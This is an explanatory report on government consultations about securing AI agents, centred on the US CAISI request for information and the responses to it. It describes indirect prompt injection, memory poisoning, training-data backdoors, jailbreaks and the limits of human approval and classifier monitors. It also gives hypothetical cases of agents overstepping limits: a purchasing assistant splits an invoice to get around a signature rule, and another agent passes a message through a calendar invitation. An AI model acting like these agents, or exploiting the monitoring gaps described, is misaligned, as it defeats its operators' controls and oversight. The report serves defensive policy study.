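# Public consultation on safeguards against manipulation and misuse of AI agents

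## What these consultations ask about, and how they work

An AI agent combines at least one generative AI model with software that gives the model tools, so that it can plan and take actions with effects outside the system. Agents write and run code, fill in web forms, answer email and move money. Governments and standards bodies preparing advice on securing agents have often begun by asking others what it should contain. Singapore published draft guidance for comment in October 2025, the United States published a list of questions in January 2026, and the United Kingdom had earlier called for views on a code of practice that later became a European standard. These consultations share many concerns, including how to stop outsiders from manipulating an agent, what to do about users who use an agent against other people, and how to divide the work between the model's developer and the company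 that deploys it.

### Why an agent is riskier than a chatbot

The definition above follows CAISI's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes mostly voluntary technical guidance. The request covers agents that can make persistent changes outside themselves, so it excludes chatbots and systems that only look up documents before they answer. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, told CAISI that "AI agent" has no settled definition yet, though its own working definition is also based on choosing actions and then taking them.

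An AI agent runs in a loop, which NIST (2025) describes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Software prompts a model, the model's output selects a function and the values to call it with, and the software runs the function and adds the result to the next prompt. Anything the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, therefore ends up in the same stream of text as the operator's instructions.

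A language model has no dependable way to tell commands from data. SQL injection exploits a similar flaw in older software. An attacker types database commands into a web form, and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix in advance what counts as command and what counts as data. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models may never have an equivalent fix. A model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, and that text has no built-in division between commands and data. David C prefers to think of the model as a "confusable deputy", a component with privileges that someone without those privileges can manipulate it into using on their behalf.

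Chatbots share the flaw, but as Anthropic puts it, a manipulated chatbot gives a bad answer and a manipulated agent takes a bad action. A person usually has to read a chatbot's answer and act on it before it causes harm, but with an agent that person may be absent. The danger comes from combining exposure to untrusted content with permission to act. An agent that reads strangers' email but holds no permissions can do little damage, and one that can move money but reads only what its operator types can't be manipulated by a stranger through what it reads. Many useful jobs need both. David C's rule of thumb for the worst case is to imagine giving the attacker the agent's tools directly.

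Respondents to the US request seem to have accepted the distinction. *Securing AI Agent Systems*, the Technology Policy Institute's summary of the filings, reports that they treated agents as categorically different from both chatbots and traditional software. *Agent Security RFI*, one of those filings, says agents differ from traditional software because they use judgement, interpreting inputs and selecting their own actions instead of executing predefined instructions.

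### Three threats to one purchasing assistant

Suppose a company's purchasing assistant is an AI agent that reads suppliers' emails, matches their invoices to orders and pays them from the company's account. A fraudster posing as a long-standing supplier emails the agent new bank details and asks for $18,400 by the end of the day.

If the assistant pays, the fraudster has manipulated it. **Manipulation**, which US agencies often call hijacking, means that an outsider causes an agent to act against the wishes of the person or organisation it works for. The method here is **indirect prompt injection**, in which the attacker places instructions in material the agent will read instead of giving them to the agent directly. NIST notes that the victim is often the agent's own user. Its taxonomy also lists ways to hide the instructions, such as placing them in a part of the page that is not displayed,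 so a clerk who opened the same email might see only an invoice.

The loss can also come later. Many agents keep notes between tasks, and Anthropic warns that an attacker can get false information saved in them. The assistant might record the new bank details as the supplier's and, a month later, send the payment for a genuine invoice to the fraudster. Any filter on incoming email would already have let the original message through.

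Attackers can also act earlier, before the company has an assistant. In **data poisoning**, they plant material in a model's training data. Developers often collect this data from published lists of web addresses, and NIST describes how an attacker could buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. In **model poisoning**, attackers offer other firms a finished model that they have already tampered with. Either method can produce a **backdoor**, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. A purchasing assistant with a backdoor might handle invoices correctly for a year and then approve any that have a certain reference number. Research that NIST cites found that backdoors can persist through a buyer's own fine-tuning and through additional safety training. CAISI listed backdoors separately from injection and poisoning, but a backdoor is still a form of manipulation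 when an outsider plants it to make the agent act against the organisation that uses it.

Unlike manipulation, **misuse** comes from an agent's own user, who is entitled to give it instructions but uses it to harm others. For example, a clerk in the purchasing department might set up a shell company and tell the assistant to pay its invoices. If the model's training leads it to refuse, the clerk may try a jailbreak, a prompt written to get round such restrictions. If the fraudster behind the false email had their own agent write it and send it to a thousand companies, they misused that agent to manipulate the agents that received the email. CAISI's request did not seek comments on the use of agents for cyberattacks, which NIST covers in separate guidance.

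An agent can also cause harm when no fraudster or dishonest clerk is involved. Suppose a manager tells the assistant to clear all overdue invoices by Friday. Company policy requires a signature for any payment above $10,000, but nobody is available to sign. The assistant splits a genuine invoice for $18,400 into two payments, each below the limit, and sends both. This is an **uninstructed action**, meaning a harmful or unauthorised action that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take. The supplier has received only what the company owed it, but the signature rule gives no protection if the assistant can avoid it by splitting payments.

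Anthropic told CAISI that NIST's existing frameworks had no category for such cases because they covered only outside adversaries and humans who misuse the system on purpose. One of its examples is an agent without email access that passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. In October 2026, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which NIST wrote with the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, gave an official definition of a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's explicit or implicit limits. Its examples include unauthorised financial transactions.

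Respondents do not always keep these categories apart. *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, uses the heading "rogue action" for unintended or harmful behaviour and names prompt injection as a core driver of it. The three US agencies instead count an action as instructed if an injected prompt or a deliberately planted backdoor caused it. The Forum would therefore classify sending the $18,400 to the fraudster as a rogue action, while the agencies would not count it as a control incident, so figures on "rogue" agents from the two sources would not be comparable.

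The difference also affects what a company should do. Anthropic notes that an agent that has to make payments does not need to be able to pay just anyone. A fixed list of approved accounts would stop the payment to the fraudster, provided the assistant cannot edit the list. It would not stop the clerk who has already had the shell company approved, or the split invoice, where the money went to the right account.

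### The forms a consultation takes

An agency issues a **request for information** before it has drafted any guidance. In the US, it is a published notice with questions that anyone may answer. CAISI addressed its notice particularly to developers, deployers and security researchers, allowed two months for responses, and marked nine questions as priorities for people short of time. It promised to consider all relevant comments received by the deadline and to post them unredacted. It did not promise to reply, and said only that responses "may inform" its work. NIST later published an overview of the responses, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026).

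When a US agency makes a binding rule through the usual public comment procedure, the Administrative Procedure Act requires it to consider the comments, and courts expect a reasoned answer to the significant ones. Agencies generally have no such duty when they issue requests for information or voluntary guidance, so respondents have little ground for complaint if the final text leaves out their proposals.

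The timing of a British **call for views** is more flexible. A department may issue one with only questions or attach a proposed text, as the UK did with its code on AI security. Anyone may respond. Under government policy, departments normally publish a response summarising what they heard, but they may reject the advice.

A **draft for comment** lets readers object to particular sentences, which makes their comments more precise, but its scope and vocabulary have already been chosen. Outsiders may also have helped to shape it. According to *CSA Releases An Addendum To Support System Owners* (2025), the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore developed its draft with industry and international partners before it invited the public to send feedback by email. NIST also reviewed the literature and spoke with experts while preparing the new edition of its attack taxonomy, which concentrates on attacks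 on agents (NIST, 2026). Hamin and colleagues (2026), who wrote that draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, include people from Northeastern University, the company ElevenLabs and the UK AI Security Institute. NIST announced the draft on 9 November and is taking comments until 18 December, which gives the public under six weeks to respond.

A **standards body's enquiry** comes near the end of drafting. ETSI, one of the European standards organisations, sends the draft of a full European standard to the national standards bodies, which gather comments in their own countries and vote. The responsible committee has to deal with the comments before the standard is final. This form of consultation gives respondents the most influence over the outcome, because a failed vote stops the text, but individuals normally have to comment through their national body.

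**Workshops** can happen at any stage. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes one on AI incidents that drew more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities, standards organisations and civil society. NIST wrote up the findings and plans to use them in revising its incident-response guidance. The host decides what goes into such a write-up, and readers may have no submissions to check it against.

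**Closed expert groups** admit members only. Task Group 8 of NIST's AI consortium covers agents' capabilities, monitoring and containment, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the group's members gave feedback on the October 2026 practices. An agency can consult a group like this early and often, and can ask about matters that a company would not discuss in public. The agency does not have to answer members formally, and outsiders may never learn what they advised.

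### Why officials have to ask

Some of CAISI's questions are about basic facts, such as whether agents are widely deployed on the open internet and how anyone could track the volume of their traffic. The companies that run agents have much of this information. For example, Anthropic was able to report from its own usage research that Claude asks for clarification on 16.4% of turns in the most complex tasks, more than twice the rate in the simplest ones. Outsiders would struggle to produce or check that figure.

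This difficulty is greater for incidents. The October practices include notifying the government and sharing information publicly, but they are voluntary, so an agency may hear of an incident only if the company chooses to report it. A public docket is poorly suited to filling this gap. CAISI posts comments unredacted, so it told respondents to leave out confidential business information, which probably covers much of what a company knows about its own failures. This is a fair argument for closed groups, despite the loss of openness.

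Companies also have an interest in what officials conclude. Anthropic used the same filing to warn against prescriptive rules that would lock in particular designs too early. It may be right, but it would also be subject to those rules. Security researchers provide a partial check because they can attack a system without relying on its maker's account of it. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes tests of an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The centre's staff used AgentDojo, a test environment from researchers at ETH Zurich, on which the model was then among the most resistant to hijacking. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of attempts. Staff then worked with testers from the UK AI Security Institute on attacks designed for that model, and the best succeeded in 81%.

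## The US request of January 2026 and the answers to it

CAISI published its request in the Federal Register on 8 January 2026 and cited its own hijacking tests as evidence of the risk. Comments were due by 9 March, and the public docket that holds them and the notice is NIST-2025-0035. FedScoop's *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices* notes that the centre used to be the AI Safety Institute. MeriTalk gives its latest name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

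### What CAISI asked

CAISI cited two provisions of federal law as its authority. One covers NIST's support for measurement research and best practices for AI systems, including their safety and robustness to attack. The other lists general functions, such as compiling data and helping industry improve its products. These are powers to study and advise, so CAISI could not compel anyone to answer and cannot enforce the resulting advice. NIST announced in *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* that the answers would inform voluntary guidelines and contribute to CAISI's own evaluations of agents, which give CAISI a way to test what respondents tell it.

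The request covers only risks that come from having a machine learning model inside the agent. CAISI divided these into attacks on a model during training or use, backdoors, and harmful behaviour by a model that nobody has tampered with. An example of the last is specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the wording of its task in a way that defeats the purpose, much as the purchasing assistant did when it split the invoice. CAISI left out flaws that agents share with other software, such as bugs in login systems. It also excluded the use of agents for cyberattacks and general comments on generative AI that the respondent did not tie to agents. A paper on jailbreaking chatbots would therefore be out of scope unless its author explained what the jailbreak could make an agent do to the outside world.

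The notice has 24 lettered questions in five groups. The last column below gives the nine priority questions.

| Group | What CAISI asked about | Priority questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threats | Threats particular to agents, how they vary, whether they hold back adoption, and what changes when several agents work together | 1(a) how the threats differ from those to ordinary software; 1(d) how they are changing |
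| 2. Practices | Controls in the model, in the surrounding software and in human oversight; updates; existing security guidelines | 2(a) which controls help and how mature they are; 2(e) which existing guidelines apply |
| 3. Assessment | Finding weaknesses during development, detecting incidents later, and what model developers should tell the firms that build on their models | 3(a) methods of assessment; 3(b) assessing one particular system |
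| 4. Deployment environments | Restricting where an agent can act, undoing its actions, its dealings with people and other systems, and monitoring | 4(a) restricting access; 4(b) changing the environment and reversing actions; 4(d) monitoring |
| 5. Other matters | Tools that would speed adoption of good practice, government's part, research, other countries and other fields | None |

Respondents seem to have followed the list of priorities. The Future of Life Institute explains in its *NIST RFI Response* that it put those questions first. The Technology Policy Institute recorded which questions each filing addressed, and the lettered questions it listed for Docusign are exactly the nine priorities. OpenAI and Hitachi also answered all nine, with some additions.

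Questions outside the nine drew fewer answers. The Institute's list marks only four filings specifically for 5(d), on how other countries are dealing with the problem, although some of those marked for the whole fifth group may also discuss it. The Institute marks eight filings specifically for 4(e), on agents' traffic on the open internet, and neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's is among them.

### Posting without redaction

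CAISI accepted comments only through regulations.gov and said it would post all relevant comments there "without change or redaction". It asked anyone who relied on research that was not widely published to include a copy, which would also become public. The notice offers no way to submit a confidential version.

The rule is useful because anyone can compare a summary of the comments with the comments themselves, but it also affects what people are willing to write. Suppose the company with the purchasing assistant had paid the fraudster $18,400 and then worked out what went wrong. An account useful to CAISI would include the wording of the email, the permissions the assistant held, the filter that missed the message and the number of other misdirected payments. In a public docket, it would also give the next fraudster a template and reveal the loss to the company's customers and insurers.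 A paragraph recommending human approval for large payments carries no such risk. Respondents therefore have good reason to send general advice and leave out the failures it was based on.

By convention, security researchers who find a flaw tell the maker first and wait for a fix before publishing. If the fix was not ready by 9 March, they had to leave the finding out of the docket or submit it without the details others would need to check it. The wait could be very long for prompt injection, which may never be fully fixed. In question 3(c), CAISI asked which disclosures by model developers might create new vulnerabilities, and how the parties could keep such information secure.

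A confidential channel might not have solved the problem, because firms have other reasons to keep quiet. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI Comments on NIST's Request for Information*, fear of antitrust enforcement may discourage competitors from working together on weaknesses in agents. The US antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and the think tank wants NIST to encourage the agencies to consider a safe harbour, a defined kind of cooperation that they would not prosecute. Some large technology firms also hesitated to share sensitive information when the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked them directly about AI and cybersecurity in a separate inquiry, according to TechTarget's *News brief*.

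### Who answered

Counts of the comments range from about 80 to more than 930. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive took the higher figure from the docket when the comment period ended. That figure includes comments from both organisations and individuals. The Technology Policy Institute counted "over 80 substantive comments" but does not explain what made a comment substantive. The document numbers in the institute's links go no higher than 0535. Some of the gap may be duplicates or comments that CAISI did not consider relevant, since it had promised to post only relevant ones. The abstract of NIST's summary gives no figure.

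The Institute's list links to 72 filings, two of them under CrowdStrike's name. About 40 came from individual companies and about a dozen from trade associations and similar industry bodies, which together make up roughly three-quarters of the list. The companies include the large model developers Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Meta or xAI. Many others, such as CrowdStrike, Okta, Palo Alto Networks and Splunk, sell security products, and several are consultancies.

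Organisations that mainly use agents are harder to find on the list, except for banks. JPMorgan Chase sent a filing, and the American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute sent one together. The list has no hospital, retailer, power company, trade union or consumer group. Four filings came from university research groups, and the only US regulator on the list is the California Privacy Protection Agency. Question 4(c) was about agents' dealings with people who are not using them directly, such as the supplier whose invoice the purchasing assistant handles. Apart from the privacy agency, hardly anyone on the list would have had those people's interests as a main concern.

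CAISI had invited security researchers in particular, but most of those on the list work for companies that sell security. Independent researchers may well be among the hundreds of commenters the Institute did not count.

The list also omits some substantial organisations. Greenstadt, Taufer and colleagues (2026) wrote *CRA and CCC’s Response to the Notice of Request for Information* for the Computing Research Association, which represents more than 270 North American research organisations. Their response is dated 11 March, two days after the deadline, and CAISI had warned that it might not consider late submissions. The Future of Life Institute, the think tank CNAS (2026) and Integrity Institute's *Response to CAISI Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* are also missing. So are the Cybersecurity Coalition and the Better Identity Coalition, two industry groups whose comments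 the Center for Cybersecurity Policy announced. Academics and civil society therefore took a somewhat larger part than the list suggests, but the overall balance is still towards industry.

Very small organisations and lone founders also responded, often to promote their own frameworks. *Response to NIST Request for Information* (Piller, 2026) proposes treating the relationship between human and machine as the basic unit of agent security. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST CAISI RFI 2025-0035* (2026) calls NIST's framing "dangerously incomplete" because an agent can be technically secure and still cause great harm through its behaviour. Neither is on the Institute's list. Leaving out such comments makes a docket of 930 much easier to read, but a digest organised around the answers is most likely to omit respondents who object to the question.

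### NIST's summary and an outside reading

NIST published its overview of the responses, by Riggs and colleagues, as report AI 800-5. The best date for publication is 18 May 2026, which appears in NIST's citation record and as the creation date on the report's web page. The page dates its latest update to 28 April, before its stated creation, probably because staff prepared it in April and entered the planned publication date in advance. One of the five authors, Peter Cihon, was the contact person for the request, so the summary is at least partly the work of the people who asked the questions.

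Riggs and colleagues report in their abstract that commenters widely agreed that agents present new security threats, that security worries hinder adoption, and that the fundamental principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting. Commenters saw several roles for government, including providing implementation guidance, helping with information sharing and promoting standards.

The abstract does not give the number of comments, explain how they were read and sorted, or mention any disagreement. The full text may cover all of this, but the abstract alone does not show whether "widely agreed" means nearly all of the 930 submissions or most of the longer ones.

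The points of agreement are also close to what the request had already assumed. CAISI said it was interested in "novel risks" and that these could curb adoption, then asked to what extent they were creating barriers. It noted that some existing defences draw on ordinary cybersecurity practice, and asked where that practice might not be appropriate. Someone who thought agents raised no new security problem had little reason to respond. The agreement may be sincere, and the commenters may be right, but a request worded like this was likely to produce it. The adoption question was not a priority, and few respondents singled it out. The Institute marks nine filings for it, though many more are marked for the first group of questions as a whole.

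The Technology Policy Institute published its digest on 2 June, two weeks after NIST's report, and does not cite it. Two economists wrote the digest, and they reached a similar view on the main points. They also found that respondents regard agents as a new kind of security problem, and that the most common position was to extend NIST's existing frameworks. Many respondents would do this with a control overlay, which selects security controls from an existing catalogue and adapts them to one kind of system. Respondents also called for a shared database of AI vulnerabilities and for channels through which industries can warn each other, which matches the information-sharing role in NIST's abstract.

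The digest names specific safeguards that the abstract omits. According to the Institute, respondents ranked indirect prompt injection as the leading threat and did not think defences inside the model were enough. Several argued for at least one layer of deterministic enforcement, meaning a fixed rule in ordinary software that allows or blocks an agent's action whatever the model outputs. Respondents most often recommended combining least privilege (giving the agent only the access its task requires) with an isolated environment and control of the agent's actions as it works. They thought monitoring was essential but immature, and that human approval should depend on how much is at stake. The Institute's ten takeaways do not include the barrier to adoption, which is prominent in NIST's abstract.

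Princeton University's *RFC AI Agent Security* predicted that most responses would concentrate on risks other than the behaviour of uncompromised models, and argued that an unreliable agent is a security problem even when nobody attacks it. The Institute's ranking suggests that the prediction was correct.

The digest also records some differences between respondents, mostly about design. Cognition AI, which makes a coding agent, wants agents to run in virtual machines rather than in containers, which are more common. Containers share the core of the host computer's operating system, so an agent that escapes from one may reach everything else on the machine. ACT, a trade association for app developers, warned NIST not to assume that everyone has the resources of the largest cloud companies.

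The liveliest argument is about how an agent should prove who it is and what it may do. Okta wants agents to have their own digital identities, and GoDaddy proposes a naming service tied to internet domains. The docket contains only part of this argument, because NIST was also taking comments on a separate paper about agents' identity and authorisation when it launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February (NIST, 2026). Those comments were due on 2 April.

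Like NIST's abstract, the digest is vague about numbers. The Institute says "almost everyone" wants to extend existing frameworks, then names six organisations. It calls prompt injection the "consensus" threat and names four organisations that want a layer of enforcement outside the model. There may be many more in each case, and readers can check through the Institute's links, but it does not publish a tally. The two summaries agree on the broad direction of opinion, but neither shows what share of respondents wanted a particular safeguard.

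### What agreement among respondents is worth

The commenters chose themselves, so their views may not represent those of the wider public, and some had a commercial reason to respond. The law firm Pillsbury advised that institutions which engaged early might help to shape standards before these influenced procurement requirements. The Technology Policy Institute points out that several companies are promoting their own approach to agent identity as the foundation for everyone, and that every other firm would have to build to whichever one NIST picked. A company that sells identity software may be giving good advice when it recommends such software, but it would probably recommend it even if the advice were bad.

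The filings are not independent either. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI commented separately, and all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which also commented. Large technology companies usually belong to several of the trade associations on the list, so one firm's opinion can enter the docket four or five times. Some repetition may also come from the request itself, in which CAISI mentioned least privilege as a defence already in use. If most of the answers mention least privilege, some respondents will have taken it from the request rather than from their own experience.

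For these reasons, a summary of the docket is useful as a guide to the range of proposals and the objections that any guidance will meet, but not as a survey of what companies think. One filing is enough to bring an idea or a difficulty to officials' attention, however few people share it.

Some opinions also deserve more weight because of who holds them. The Institute lists the Frontier Model Forum among those who want at least one layer of enforcement outside the model. The Forum's developers presumably want customers to trust their models, so this advice is more persuasive from them than from a company that sells such a layer. But telling customers to add their own controls also moves some of the responsibility from developers to customers, which could also explain the advice.

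None of this can establish whether a safeguard works. If every respondent had recommended a fixed list of approved accounts for the purchasing assistant, NIST would know that the idea was popular, but not how much fraud it prevents. To measure that, someone would have to attack the assistant with and without the list and compare the attack success rates (the share of attempts in which the attacker gets what they want). They would also have to count the genuine suppliers who went unpaid because they were not on the list. The Technology Policy Institute notes that two think tanks cited attacks that got past defences more than 90% of the time. If fifty respondents had cited the same experiments, the evidence would be no stronger.

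Many respondents could not have supplied such results. The Frontier Model Forum told CAISI that agent security is still a young field and that agents remain hard to evaluate for vulnerabilities. A company could also have honestly reported a misleadingly good result if it had tried only existing attacks, which succeeded far less often in CAISI's hijacking tests than attacks designed for the model.

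## The case for safeguards in the model and in the user's hands

The purchasing assistant is useful only if it acts on requests from outsiders, such as invoices, so its developer can't tell it to ignore every instruction it finds in an email. A supplier may ask the company to put an order number in the payment reference or to hold back payment for a damaged delivery, and a good clerk would do both. The fraudster's request to use new bank details looks much the same, and such requests are sometimes genuine because suppliers do change banks.

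A fixed list of approved accounts would block a genuine supplier with a new bank until someone updated the list. Fixed rules also cover only what their writers foresaw, which is how the assistant got round the signature rule by splitting an invoice. A model that understood the purpose of the signature would have waited for one. The best argument for putting safeguards in the model is that it can weigh an unusual request against the user's purpose when it acts, even where nobody has written a rule.

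Anthropic told CAISI that developers should build agents that recognise and manage risk as they work, so that security does not depend entirely on a person reviewing each step. It conceded that whether an unplanned route to a goal is resourceful or unwanted often depends on context the agent cannot see.

### Training a model to resist manipulation

Anthropic trains Claude to resist prompt injection using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for the results the developer wants. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks* describes a similar approach for OpenAI's browser. OpenAI trains language models to write injections that unfold over many steps. When these models find a new class of attack that works, OpenAI trains an updated agent to resist it. Parker's *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (2025)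 reports that Google also trains its Gemini models on known attacks.

For the purchasing assistant, the attacker model would write thousands of fake supplier emails. Training would have to reward the assistant for paying genuine invoices as well as for resisting fraud, because a model rewarded only for resisting fraud could learn to reject every invoice.

Developers also train models to rank instructions by source. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the order as system, developer, user and tool. In the purchasing example, OpenAI's safety policy would come first, followed by the company's settings for the assistant, the manager's requests and the supplier's email, which the model receives as tool output. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it does not conflict with a higher one, so the assistant should ignore any instruction in an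 email to disregard its payment limits.

To teach this, OpenAI generates conversations in which, for example, a higher-ranked message limits the model to answering "yes" or "no" and a lower-ranked one is written to make it say something else. A short program then checks whether the reply obeyed the higher-ranked message. OpenAI keeps the tasks this simple because a model can fail a complicated instruction for reasons unrelated to rank, and because a second model acting as judge can make mistakes. It also varies the tasks so that no single trick, such as refusing everything, scores well on all of them. After this training, a version of GPT-5 Mini was hardly more likely to refuse harmless requests, but its win rate in chat comparisons with the older o1 model fell from 71% to 66%.

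Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, notes that in an earlier paper OpenAI argued against training models to refuse every instruction in untrusted text, because some of those instructions are harmless and refusing them may give users a worse experience. OpenAI instead proposed training models to consider whether a lower-ranked instruction supports the goals of the higher-ranked ones. A supplier's request for an order number, for example, would pass that test.

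The fraudster's email might pass it too. If nobody has told the assistant to use only the accounts on file, "here are our new bank details" does not conflict with "pay our suppliers". The company can help by adding an instruction never to change bank details because of an email, which the model can then rank above the fraudster's request. Even then, the ranking is a learned tendency, and a persuasive enough email may overcome it.

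### Classifiers that check inputs and actions

A classifier is a separate model or component that sorts material into categories such as "safe" and "suspicious". Anthropic told CAISI that it uses classifiers to look for injections in what Claude reads, what it produces and its activations (the model's internal numerical states as it works). In Chrome, a classifier checks each page the agent sees while the main model plans its next step. If the classifier finds that a page contains content meant to divert the agent, Chrome blocks actions based on that page.

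OpenAI has doubts about relying on filters for incoming text. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), published two days after CAISI's deadline, reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the tricks fraudsters use on people. One email from 2025 posed as a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring. It listed ordinary tasks and also claimed that the reader's AI assistant had full authorisation to retrieve employee data and submit it to an outside address. To catch such a message, a filter has to detect a lie, often without the facts that would expose it. The fraudster's email to the purchasing assistant may be even harder to catch, since its only false statement could be an account number.

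Another approach is to check each action the agent proposes. Chrome's User Alignment Critic is a separate model that receives the user's goal and a description of each proposed action, but not the unfiltered web page, so instructions on the page cannot reach it directly. It rejects actions that do not serve the goal and prompts the main model to plan again.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar check for Claude Code, its coding agent. A classifier receives the user's messages and the actions Claude proposes. Anthropic removes Claude's own explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, and removes tool outputs because they can contain injected instructions. The drawback is that the classifier may lack the information to trace where a detail came from. For the purchasing assistant, it would receive the manager's request to pay overdue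 invoices and a proposed payment of $18,400 to a supplier, which appear to match. It could detect the fraud only if the company also gave it the account on file.

### Ways for the user to step in

Configurable tool permissions let a user decide in advance what the agent may do freely, what requires approval and what it may never do. The company could let the assistant read invoices without asking, require approval for payments and forbid changes to supplier records. Anthropic would like permissions to apply within tools as well, so that an agent could read the invoices mailbox without seeing all the company's email. It says support for such narrow permissions is still uneven.

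Plan review lets the user decide earlier, before the agent starts making changes. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, Claude can read files and ask questions but cannot change anything until it has presented a plan. If the purchasing assistant worked this way, the manager would see all of Friday's payments together, including two of $9,200 for the same invoice. Someone approving those two payments an hour apart could easily miss the duplication. Anthropic notes that plan review works only if plans are short enough for people to read. The manager also can't review what the agent has not yet read, so catching a fraudulent email that arrives after approval requires another check.

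Anthropic also trains Claude to ask when it is unsure what the user wants. In Anthropic's example, a user tells an agent to delete "all emails from the last month and all emails from a specific person". The user may have meant only that person's emails from the last month, and asking first would prevent a large and possibly permanent loss.

Questions are less useful against manipulation, because an assistant that has accepted the fraudster's email as genuine has no uncertainty to report. Claude also pauses mostly for reasons other than security. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), while requests for approval or confirmation before an action made up 11%.

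Anthropic wants agents to pause before actions that are hard to undo, even if the original instruction could be read as permission. Sending money to a stranger's account would be a good example. ChatGPT takes a similar approach to data. When it detects that the agent is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, it either blocks the transfer or shows the user exactly what would be sent and asks for confirmation. This is better than asking "allow this action?" because it gives the user something to check. Similarly, the purchasing assistant could show the old and new account numbers side by side.

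### How much approval catches

Most of the available evidence on approvals comes from Anthropic and concerns Claude Code. New users let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by their 750th session the share is over 40%. They also interrupt it more as they gain experience, from 5% of turns at the start to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder, a technology news site, was more skeptical and pointed out that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

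The reasons users interrupted Claude also make Anthropic's interpretation less reassuring. They most often stepped in to correct Claude or supply missing technical context (32%), or because it was slow, hanging or excessive (17%). These interruptions show that people are paying some attention, but not that they would notice an attack.

When Claude Code asks for permission, users nearly always grant it. Anthropic first reported an approval rate of 93%, and later reported 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, took the earlier figure and Anthropic's remarks about "approval fatigue" as an admission that human approval was not working as a meaningful control. The approval rate alone doesn't prove this, because most requests are probably harmless and a careful reviewer would approve those too.

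A better test is to include a dangerous request and see whether people reject it. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company, which replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers rejected only six that the classifier would have allowed, so requiring both checks would have caught 943. Fatigue also seems to have mattered, since testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

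The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so employees handling their company's money might be more careful. Anthropic also used the study to justify a product decision. These objections only partly weaken the finding, because the testers caught so few dangerous requests that employees three times as good at catching them would still miss more than half.

Anthropic has responded by handing routine approvals to the classifier. It introduced this "auto mode" on 24 March 2026 (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026), two weeks after telling CAISI that approving individual actions remained an important backstop. In August it made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code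 returns to manual approval.

Anthropic expects people to do better with larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This is encouraging, but people may reject a plan because they dislike its design. Nobody has reported a matching experiment with dangerous plans.

A classifier that replaces the person must still judge what the user wants. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far, the classifier missed 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. These errors count against the argument that models can judge whether an action fits the user's purpose. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

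OpenAI relies more on confirmations, though it says its data-transfer check rarely needs them. According to The Decoder, it also advises users to read confirmation requests carefully and avoid broad instructions, such as telling an agent to review their email and take whatever action is needed. Narrow instructions should help because they make it harder for an attacker's request to look like part of the task. Advice to read carefully is unlikely to help much by a user's fiftieth confirmation request, so keeping these requests rare is probably the more useful part of OpenAI's approach.

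### Matching oversight to the stakes

ServiceNow, Docusign, Intuit and Okta all told CAISI that human oversight should increase with an agent's autonomy and the stakes of its actions, according to the Technology Policy Institute. Docusign's example was an agent that renews a $1 million contract without a checkpoint. The evidence on approvals supports this idea, because a person can investigate each of three requests a day but will approve most of 300 by habit.

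The company might let the purchasing assistant pay ordinary invoices to accounts the company has used before, with a weekly review of the records. Before the assistant paid a new account, a clerk would have to phone the supplier on a number already on file. Invoices above $10,000 would require a signature, even if the assistant split them into smaller payments. The amount alone would be a poor measure of the stakes, because a first payment of $40 to a fraudster's account could make that account look familiar and let much larger payments through later.

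People seem to supervise agents least closely on the tasks where agents have the most to decide, which is where the four firms want more oversight. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on highly complex ones. Claude classified the actions and tended to overestimate human involvement, so the true figures are probably lower. Complex tasks are also not necessarily risky.

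Anthropic draws a different policy lesson, arguing that governments should focus on whether people can monitor agents and intervene effectively. It opposes requiring people to approve every action, because this would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. The company has an interest in the outcome, but its experiment gives good reason to doubt that such a requirement would work.

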